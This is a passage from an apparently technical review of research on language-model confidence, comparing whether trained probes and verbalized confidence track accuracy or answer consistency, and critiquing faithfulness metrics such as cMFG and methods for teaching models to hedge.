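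On these held-out categories, confidence after training had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated percentages. The discussion below concerns only the trained probe.

Yax and colleagues then compared the probe's confidence with both accuracy and consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Plotted against accuracy, confidence formed a U, high for questions the model reliably got right, lower at intermediate accuracy, and high again for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was far lower.

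On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across all ten models, the correlation with accuracy averaged 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the MMLU-Pro and medical datasets, and 0.27 higher on the arithmetic ones.

A negative difference does not mean that the training failed. Suppose a predictor can tell that the model puts 0.94 on one option but can't tell whether that option is right, and suppose that such favorites are right 80% of the time. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy:

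0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.756

This estimate is 0.74 too high for every firm error, but no other single number would do better overall. If the favorites were right only 25% of the time, the same formula would give 0.25, so such a predictor should not go below chance unless the model does worse than guessing. We would expect both the U and the floor at 25% from a predictor that uses the model's firmness and its beliefs about the answer. To do better, the predictor would need information about the answer that the model doesn't use when it answers.

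### Questions near the training data and far from it

The arithmetic result may be specific to arithmetic, or it may come from the similarity between the training and test questions. The held-out arithmetic category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set contained multiplications by larger numbers. No other MMLU-Pro category resembles philosophy that closely. To separate the two explanations, Yax and colleagues tested every trained predictor on all five datasets. The table shows accuracy correlation minus consistency correlation, so positive numbers mean that confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

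| Trained on | Tested on | Probe on the final layer | Probe halfway through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy only on arithmetic. Predictors trained on the other subjects tracked consistency on every subject, including arithmetic. Predictors therefore track accuracy on arithmetic only after training on similar questions.

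Yax and colleagues looked for the same effect at the level of single questions. They used a small embedding model to measure how far each of the 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, and computed whether the confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency:

|accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

This number rose with distance (a correlation of 0.49), meaning that confidence resembled consistency more for questions further from the training data. But arithmetic problems resemble one another much more than medical questions do, so the trend may partly reflect the difference between the datasets. Yax and colleagues also averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models before comparing them, so the analysis can't show what is specific to any one model.

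The correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed about level. On MMLU-Pro and medicine, confidence first followed consistency on both the training and test questions. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The predictors were apparently memorizing which training questions the model got wrong. On arithmetic, this first phase was very brief, and confidence then came to track accuracy on the test questions too.

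*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) had reported a related result two years earlier. Probes trained to predict the entropy of a model's sampled answers detected errors on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained on correctness. The paper suggests this is because entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states represent entropy more directly than they represent truth.

Yax and colleagues trained all the predictors again with the probe halfway through the network. The final layer is about to produce the option probabilities, so a probe there could read consistency off almost directly, without any deeper self-assessment. With the probe in the middle, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and medicine by about the same margin. On arithmetic, confidence almost stopped tracking accuracy, as the last column of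 the table shows. So the consistency signal is available well before the network produces an answer, and whatever predicted accuracy on arithmetic needed the later layers.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues interpret the two signals as two kinds of self-knowledge. They treat consistency tracking as first-person knowledge, because the signal reflects how concentrated the model's own beliefs about the options are. Every question produces such beliefs, which would explain why the signal transfers to new subjects and why the models learn it quickly. Accuracy tracking resembles third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its graded record how well it does on certain questions, as an observer with the same record could. They compare this second kind to knowing someone's taste in films, which tells you little about their taste in food.

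Of the three hypotheses, the first-person signal corresponds to firmness and the third-person signal to difficulty, learned from one model's grades. Neither signal clearly supports the own-knowledge hypothesis, on which the model detects whether it is right. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes with high consistency. They cite *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* (Caziot and Mamassian, 2021), which reports two experiments that biased people's perception, for example by adapting them to a stimulus beforehand. People's confidence followed their biased perception, and they did not notice the bias.

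The third-person label fits the arithmetic results less well than it first appears. All 12,000 test questions in each arithmetic dataset belong to one category, so a predictor that had learned only that category's error rate would give every question the same confidence, which would have no correlation with accuracy. A correlation of 0.99 requires much finer distinctions between questions. The predictor may have learned how errors grow with the number of digits, which an observer could learn too.

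The copy may also have learned arithmetic from its training labels. If the original model puts 0.94 on option B and the label is 0.02, the label implies that B is wrong, and the training set contained 108,000 such problems. A copy that had learned to multiply could find the correct option and estimate how much probability the original gave it. This would also explain why the probe needed the later layers. But an outsider with a calculator and the original's option probabilities could do the same, so this ability would reflect knowledge of multiplication more than self-knowledge.

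The first-person label has a different problem, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions consistently without having any belief about the subject. Ding gave GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The content of its most frequent answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and for GPT-4.1 the figure was 56%. Both models also chose "D" too rarely, regardless of the text beside it. Yax and colleagues presented the options in one order, so some of the consistency that their predictors learned to track may have been a preference for certain letters. Such a preference is part of the model's state, but it reveals hardly anything about what the model knows.

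### Could consistency stand in for shared difficulty?

The first-person reading also assumes that an outsider could not predict how consistently a model answers. Yax and colleagues trained each model only on its own accuracy, so they did not test whether another model could have produced the same estimates. If all models answer the same questions inconsistently, a predictor could estimate consistency just by judging how hard a question is.

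In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's instability on a problem predicts how many other models get it wrong. They used eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC. They measured difficulty for each model as the error rate of the other seven, so that the model's own mistakes could not affect the measure.

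One of their signals is inconsistency across rewordings. They reworded each problem in seven ways without changing its meaning, for instance as a dialogue, with the options in a table, or in Chinese, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers disagreed. On one problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B chose the correct option, E, in the original wording. Over the seven rewordings it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer twice. The two E answers form one matching pair and the three A answers form three, so 17 of the 21 pairs disagree, an inconsistency of 0.81. Six of the eight models got this problem wrong.

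The table gives the average rank correlation between each signal and the other models' error rate, on all problems and on those the model itself answered correctly.

| Signal from one model | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, correct only | E2H-AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
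| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Average token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

When a model's answers to a problem vary across repeated samples, other models are more likely to fail that problem, even if the first model solves it. Bao and colleagues also found this relationship on MMLU, reading comprehension and logical deduction for all three models they tested there, although the difficulty score presumably rested on only two other models in each case. Consistency therefore partly reflects difficulty that models share. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) used the certainty of several language models to predict how many students would answer an exam question correctly, and found that certainty was among the most useful inputs.

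Human confidence seems to work similarly. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, summarize experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. Confidence rose with the popularity of the chosen answer, even on questions that most people got wrong, where confident people were less likely to be right. They propose that each person draws a few clues from a pool shared by people of similar background and feels confident when the clues agree, so one person's self-consistency predicts what other people will choose.

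However, people do not always share the same clues. In a memory task, participants predicted how well they would remember pairs of words. For related words, the strength of one person's prediction was a good guide to other people's predictions. For unrelated words, it was no guide to other people's predictions but was still of some use in predicting the same person's later judgement. Language models trained on overlapping text might likewise share clues for some questions and not for others.

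Different models share some of their firm errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. Ding found similar agreement in a small test of models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from their usual preferences among wrong options.

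The size of the correlations, however, is evidence that confidence reflects more than general difficulty. If Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on medical questions reflected only how hard the questions are for models in general, it could not correlate with Qwen's consistency more strongly than general difficulty does, assuming roughly linear relationships. The correlation between Qwen's confidence and its consistency was 0.94. In the results of Bao and colleagues, the correlation between one model's inconsistency and general difficulty is a little over 0.5. Noise in the difficulty score lowers that figure somewhat, because two separate groups of four models ranked the difficulty of the HARP problems only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.519. The usual correction for this noise raises the figure to about 0.6, still far below 0.94.

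The comparison is rough because it sets medical recall against competition mathematics and uses two different measures of consistency, and the 0.94 comes from a single model. A predictor that reads the whole question could also judge difficulty better than the error rate of seven models does. Even so, the gap is large enough that the fine-tuned predictor likely has information about how firmly its own model holds an answer, beyond what general difficulty provides. That would fit the experiments in which models predicted their own simple behaviour better than other models could, and the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions but not in mathematics.

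Models differ greatly in how consistent they are. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B was completely certain of its answer in about 90% of cases on a mixture of business, economics and medical questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were certain in only 20% to 30%. But two models with different overall levels of certainty could still agree perfectly about which questions are harder, so these differences don't settle whether confidence reports a model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question. Moran and Whiting found a similar pattern on factual recall, where models mostly shared one sense of difficulty but set different thresholds for saying yes.

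A decisive version of the experiment would train copies of models A and B to predict A's accuracy, then compare how closely each copy's stated confidence tracks A's consistency on new subjects. The best test questions would be those that A answers consistently and B does not. If B's copy did as well as A's on these questions, the signal that Yax and colleagues call first-person would also be available to another model.

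### Teaching a model to put its samples into words

The predictors in these experiments never write a number. Other work uses repeated sampling to create labels for verbalized confidence, so that the model learns to state in one response an estimate that would otherwise require many samples. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) samples a model repeatedly, groups answers with the same meaning, adjusts their frequencies to match accuracy on held-out questions, and fine-tunes the model to state the adjusted values in words along with its answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the share of samples that match the most frequent answer as the label.

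Labels of this kind are designed to make the model's stated confidence match how consistently it gives an answer across samples. Adjusting them improves calibration but can't separate consistent errors from consistent correct answers. If answers that appear in 94% of samples are right 80% of the time, the adjustment lowers the label from 94% to 80% for all of them, including the fifth that are wrong.

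*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this approach on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in a study whose plan and success criteria were registered before any evaluation. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The number of correct answers set each question's confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Fine-tuning then taught the model to write its most frequent answer followed by that percentage.

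These labels measure sampled accuracy, although the study describes them as self-consistency. They depend on the answer key. Ten identical wrong answers would have a consistency of 1, but here they get a label of 5%. Yax and colleagues also trained on sampled accuracy.

To avoid teaching the model false answers, the study followed its registered plan and kept only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including almost all of those with low confidence labels. Of the 1,107 that remained, the model had answered 963 (87%) correctly all ten times. Nearly every label was therefore 95%, and the model could reduce its training error by always writing 95%. It learned to do essentially that, and under the registered rules the project had to stop.

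The later rescue, labeled exploratory in the study, removed the filter and changed nothing else. The table gives the results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions.

| | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Share of answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy of the answers | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

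A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages reached an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice with the format. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with and without the filter, which suggests that the false answers in the unfiltered training set did not cause the drop.

The rescued model uses only two confidence levels. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct. Both levels are about 17 or 18 percentage points too extreme, so the model separates right from wrong answers fairly well but is not well calibrated. The extreme levels follow from the training labels, since for 85% of the training questions the model's sampled answers had been either all right or all wrong.

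The study estimates that the model's stated confidence recovers about 77.5% of the signal in the ten samples, by comparing its AUROC with the AUROC of 0.999 for the number of correct samples. This overstates the success because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured by the margin over 0.5, stated confidence recovers 55%. Counting correct samples also requires the answer key, so the count can't serve as an alternative source of confidence.

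Signals available without the answer key make better comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a linear probe on the model's middle layer reached 0.837. So the model's internal state already contained more than enough information to account for the new confidence, and fine-tuning may simply have connected that information to the confidence the model states.

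On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the rescued model wrote its answers in a different format, which a different program had to read, and the shuffled control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions. The study offers several explanations, including that the shorter format lets the model show knowledge it already had.

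The rescue shows that a small model can learn to say "5%" and "95%" on mostly the right questions, but not what the model uses to decide. A surface feature such as an obscure subject could identify many of the 729 questions that the model never got right. The study lists reliance on such features among the threats to its conclusions, but it had no second model or question-only predictor to test for this.

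The labels also cannot separate firmness from accuracy, because a model scores zero out of ten whether it repeats one false answer or gives ten different ones. Sorting the never-correct questions by whether the wrong answers agreed would help. If the rescued model stated 95% mainly where its earlier errors had all been the same, its stated confidence would be tracking firmness, even though it had been trained to say 5% on all of those questions.

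## Measures of faithfulness between stated and intrinsic uncertainty

Faithfulness research compares how confident a model sounds with how confident it is, regardless of whether its answers are correct. A model that gives the same false answer in every sample is confident in that answer, so it is faithful if it states the answer confidently. Researchers mostly study ordinary wording rather than percentages, since "He was born in 1961" conveys more confidence than "I think he was born in 1961". In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced a score for how well a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence.

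### Scoring one answer

The method first splits a response into assertions. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a response states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." These are two assertions, and the second sounds less certain. The method then assigns each assertion two numbers between 0 and 1.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to an assertion, judging only from the response. Yona and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra model estimate it. Intrinsic confidence is the share of newly sampled answers that do not contradict the assertion. They drew 20 more answers to each question and had Gemini Ultra look for contradictions. They count contradictions rather than matches because models often vary the amount of detail in their answers. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are different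 but compatible answers to a question about Obama's birthplace.

The faithfulness of a response with N assertions is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model gives a one-assertion answer in words that sound 0.9 certain. Of ten further samples, six agree with the answer and four contradict it. The intrinsic confidence is 0.6, the gap is 0.3, and the faithfulness is 0.7. If the same answer had sounded 0.3 certain, its faithfulness would still be 0.7, because hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little.

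### Averaging over levels of confidence

The simplest way to score a dataset is to average the faithfulness of its responses, but this average can make one model look more faithful than another when neither adapts its wording to its confidence. If a model always sounds fully certain, the gap between its stated and intrinsic confidence is one minus its intrinsic confidence, so its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence. If two such models have average intrinsic confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the first looks much more faithful.

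Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the responses into ten equally wide bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results equally. For a model that is usually confident, the few answers in a low-confidence bin together count as much as the many in a high-confidence bin. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 whatever its average confidence, because it does badly in the low-confidence bins and well in the high-confidence ones.

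### A speaker who ignores the question

cMFG imitates a model whose intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so we can work out what a speaker who pays no attention to the question would score. Let the speaker always sound certain to degree d. On the share d of answers where intrinsic confidence is below d, the average gap is d/2. On the remaining share, 1 − d, it is (1 − d)/2. Therefore:

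cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

Constant full certainty (d = 1) scores 0.5, while constant half-certainty (d = 0.5) scores 0.75. The table adds some other speakers.

| Speaker | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds fully certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds fully certain or fully doubtful, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds certain to a random degree between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always sounds half certain | 0.25 | 0.75 |
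| Follows its confidence exactly, but squeezed into the range from 0.8 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sounds exactly as certain as it is | 0 | 1 |

The half-certain speaker scores 0.75 while conveying nothing about any answer. The squeezed speaker scores only 0.60, even though it ranks all its answers perfectly, so a listener who knew its habits could recover its confidence in each one. cMFG combines in one score whether the wording follows the model's confidence and whether the overall level of certainty is right.

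Yona and colleagues set the baseline at 0.5 because, they argue, a speaker who always answers decisively and one who answers at a random level of decisiveness both score 0.5. This is correct for the decisive speaker, but it holds for the random one only if the speaker picks between the two extremes. In a later overview, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias give 0.5 as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence, but such strategies can score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. They do warn that a model that hedges uniformly gives no signal, but they present this as a weakness of calibration and offer faithfulness as the remedy. The definition of faithfulness supports them, since only a speaker who adapts to each answer can score 1. However, the baselines omit a speaker who always expresses half certainty, and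 that speaker would beat most real models.

For the question of where confidence comes from, a speaker who judges only difficulty is more worrying. Suppose it sounds 0.75 certain when a question looks easy and 0.25 certain when it looks hard. Suppose also that the model's intrinsic confidence is above 0.5 on 80% of the easy-looking questions and below 0.5 on 80% of the hard-looking ones. The average gap is 0.125 where the guess is right and 0.5 where it is wrong:

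cMFG = 1 − (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

This speaker needs no access to the model's state. An 80% success rate may be optimistic, but intrinsic confidence correlates with question difficulty, as Bao and colleagues found when they used one model's unstable answers to predict other models' errors. So a high cMFG shows that a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, but not that the model used that confidence to choose the wording.

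Yona and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that models may learn rules of thumb, such as always hedging when the question names someone obscure, and so copy the style of faithful uncertainty without detecting their own internal state. The remedies they list include comparisons between models, like those Kapoor and colleagues ran for correctness, and experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations to test whether the model detects it.

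### What prompting achieves

In the 2024 experiments, five models from Google and OpenAI answered questions from PopQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models never hedged, and their cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the scores a little, with a best result of 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA and a next best of 0.63 for GPT-4. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak relation. The models hedged some answers they were sure of and sounded decisive about others they were unsure of. The 2026 overview gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for state-of-the-art models, all of which is below the half-certain speaker's score.

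Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *MetaFaith*, with 16 models, ten datasets and five prompts. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No single prompt worked best for all models.

They then tried what they call metacognitive prompts. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a system instruction that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. Averaged over the datasets, this raised cMFG by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. They also tested a version that only encouraged hedging, without the description of self-awareness. These are the results on PopQA. Ranges cover the prompts written by the two models.

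| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging language only | Full metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive framing, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, helps in every row, but the hedging language alone accounts for between half and nearly four fifths of the gain. Hedging more can raise the score even if the hedges don't track the model's confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.50. If a prompt made it sound half certain on a random 80% of its answers, it would score 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70. None of the scores in the table exceeds 0.75, so we can't tell from these averages whether the prompts taught the models to follow their confidence or just to sound less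 sure.

A correlation between decisiveness and confidence would help measure faithfulness, because random hedging does not raise it. Liu and colleagues report this correlation for the ordinary prompts, computed from dataset averages. It was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

Liu and colleagues also applied methods designed to align confidence with accuracy. Rescaling a model's confidences by a fitted factor raised cMFG in some cases and lowered it in others. Two more elaborate methods lowered it from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that calibration and faithfulness are separate properties. That is true by definition, but the drop is suspiciously large. A model that sounded fully certain whenever it was unsure, and fully doubtful whenever it was sure, would still score about 0.25 on short answers spread over all ten bins.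 Scores of 0.10 probably mean that some bins were empty.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to how well their own sampled answers agree. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and scored each answer by the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They then converted this share into a hedge, using a table based on research into how people interpret such words. If seven of ten answers name Woody Allen as the director of a film, each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, a share of 0.67, and is marked "likely". An answer that all the others contradict is marked "impossible".

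Another language model then rewrote the sentence to include the hedge. A variant that used less compute added the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely." Fine-tuning on these answers taught the model to produce answer and hedge together. Yax and colleagues used an answer key to make their training labels, but no step here did, so the method targets firmness directly. In the evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged decisiveness and contradictions. The table shows cMFG on PopQA.

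| | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge as a separate sentence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

OLMo2 13B did nearly as well on other question sets, Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77). Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and variant, and the mix of answers it gave across samples barely changed.

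The fine-tuned OLMo2 13B's score of 0.78 is only slightly above that of the half-certain speaker, but the model used the whole scale on PopQA, from "impossible" (34% of answers) to "certain" (2%). Its hedges also varied between answers to the same question. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, it usually called Woody Allen "very likely" or "quite likely", but in a sample where it named someone else, it called that answer "almost impossible". A model that had learned only how hard the question was would have hedged both answers alike. Such examples are evidence against the simplest difficulty rule, although another model that knew the film could have made the same distinction by judging the answers.

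Eikema and colleagues also trained a numerical version that never writes its confidence. Instead, an output added to the network estimates the intrinsic confidence from the question and the answer. This version had the highest cMFG, 0.81 on PopQA, but about 99% of its estimates lie between 0.1 and 0.8, and none is higher. Its largest errors are therefore on questions where the model is very confident. Only 8 of its 932 answers had a faithfulness below 0.5, but the half-certain speaker, who always states 0.5, would have none, because intrinsic confidence can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. Part of the numerical version's lead may therefore come from avoiding extreme estimates.

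Eikema and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with versions of the same models without the fine-tuning, given different prompts. The gains show that fine-tuning works better than prompting, but not what the fine-tuned models rely on. One way to find out would be to train a question-only predictor and a different language model on the same hedged answers, then compare how faithfully each hedges. A topic's error rate helps predict grades in training on accuracy, but it is a less useful shortcut here because the labels differ between two answers to the same question.

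The hedges can also be misread. The fine-tuned model described more than half of its PopQA answers as impossible or almost impossible. A person who reads "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of *Two of Us*" will probably take it as a denial, but Elsley is the model's best guess, and the score counts the sentence as a tentative answer.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The model writes a numerical confidence after each sentence. It earns a reward when these numbers match the consistency of its samples, with further rewards for accuracy, calibration and format. It also has to predict how faithful it has been, which means the share of its confidences that fall within a set distance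 of the intrinsic ones. The training reinforces a response with above-average faithfulness more strongly if this prediction was good. The extra factor is:

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, Z is 0.84 and the factor is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction, so even a poor self-assessment reduces a response's reinforcement by only 8%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and they report that gains from training on a single dataset carried over to other tasks.

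Counting how many stated confidences fall close to the target prevents a model from scoring well by always stating 50% confidence. If close means within 0.1 and intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a model would be close on only 20% of sentences. But a model that gives consistent answers nearly all the time would be close on almost every sentence if it always stated full confidence. After this training, a separate language model turns the numbers into hedged prose, so the hedges readers see are not the trained model's own words.

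### Does a hedge mean the same thing everywhere?

Decisiveness depends on how people read words, and a model might use words in its own way. If it used "perhaps" whenever about 90% of its samples agreed, it would score badly on faithfulness, but anyone who knew the habit could interpret it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such habits in 13 models on 11 datasets. The models had no confidence training, and the prompt told them to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each model and dataset, Liu and Cohan defined a hedge's meaning as the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another kind of hedge.

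These meanings were fairly stable within one dataset, where the average confidence learned from training questions differed from the model's confidence in test sentences by 0.08 to 0.16. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the meanings came from a different dataset. The two newest Gemini models had among the smallest errors, but their hedges also differed least from one another in meaning. If every hedge goes with almost the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict and the hedges carry little information.

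The order of the hedges seemed more stable. For most models, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher. But much of this correlation came from the contrast between sentences with and without hedges, which most of the models distinguished more reliably than they distinguished "probably" from "possibly". When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without hedges, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

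The same hedge tended to go with higher intrinsic confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. For ten of the 13 models, this correlation was 0.47 or higher. The results suggest that models use hedges relative to the task, so that "I think" goes with lower intrinsic confidence on a hard dataset than on an easy one. If a model hedged by difficulty alone, on one fixed scale, a given hedge would go with about the same confidence on every dataset, and harder datasets would just contain more of the doubtful hedges.

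### What the score leaves out

A model can be perfectly faithful and still wrong. If all 20 samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia, asserting this without hedging scores 1. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence, using the example of a model trained on conspiracy theories that is highly confident in a falsehood, so that hedging would misrepresent its state. The 2026 overview calls such errors "honest mistakes", and Eikema and colleagues list them among the limits of their method. The same errors produced the U shape in Yax and colleagues' confidence plots.

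Researchers must also choose how to measure intrinsic confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before answering. They scored the decisiveness of each step with one judge and measured intrinsic confidence in three ways. The first method uses only the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens. The second weights token probabilities using the network's hidden states and carries over confidence from earlier steps. The third restarts the model before a step, samples ten continuations, and counts how many are consistent with the original step. The table gives averages over five datasets for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

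| Source of intrinsic confidence | Confidence, DeepSeek | Confidence, QwQ | Faithfulness, DeepSeek | Faithfulness, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and hidden states | 0.730 | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.766 | 0.694 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.682 | 0.760 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

The DeepSeek model is more faithful by two of the measures and less faithful by repeated sampling, although the reasoning and its wording are the same in each case. The scale is also partly arbitrary, because the token-probability method divides its raw score by 8 to fit it between 0 and 1. Dividing by 10 would lower nearly every confidence by a fifth and so change the faithfulness scores, with no change in the model. Gani and colleagues advise caution about drawing conclusions from any single estimator. They also found that the prompts that helped ordinary models largely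 failed to help these models.

These scores use a revised measure, cMFG\*, because the average confidence of a long reasoning text stays within a narrow range and leaves many of the ten original bins empty. cMFG\* averages only over the range of confidence that the model uses. This avoids empty bins but helps a speaker who sounds equally certain about every question. If that certainty is at the midpoint of a range of width w, it differs from the model's confidence by w/4 on average. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.9, a speaker who always sounds 0.75 certain would score 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925.

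Measured faithfulness also depends on the judge that scores decisiveness. In the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues tested judges on 300 answers with known hedges and compared the scores with human ratings of those hedges. Scores from their own combination of judge and prompt correlated with the human ratings at 0.665, compared with 0.210 for the original setup of Yona and colleagues. Human readers also disagree about how much certainty a word like "likely" conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the confidence a phrase expresses as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, and measures faithfulness by comparing distributions.

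The studies also sample differently. Eikema and colleagues drew random samples from the model, whereas the MetaFaith study used beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs. For OLMo2 13B on PopQA, with prompts that did not ask for hedges, Eikema and colleagues report a cMFG of 0.52, and the MetaFaith study reports 0.32. This gap of 0.20 is almost as large as the gain that Eikema and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning the same model. The studies also used different judges and prompts, so the published figures do not show which difference caused the gap.

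## Tests of whether stated confidence matches what the model does

Faithfulness scores compare a model's wording with its own repeated answers. Researchers can also compare its stated confidence with its choices. If stated confidence is based on an internal state, that state should also guide decisions such as whether to answer or abstain. Changing the state should then change both the stated confidence and the decision.

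When a model's stated confidence matches its decisions, such as whether to abstain, that is evidence that it isn't just writing a plausible number unrelated to its other behavior. But an internal estimate of how hard the question looks, rather than the model's own knowledge, could also produce the match. A model could lower its confidence on every hard-looking question and abstain on the same ones, and altering that estimate would change both.

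### Confidence as a guide to the next decision

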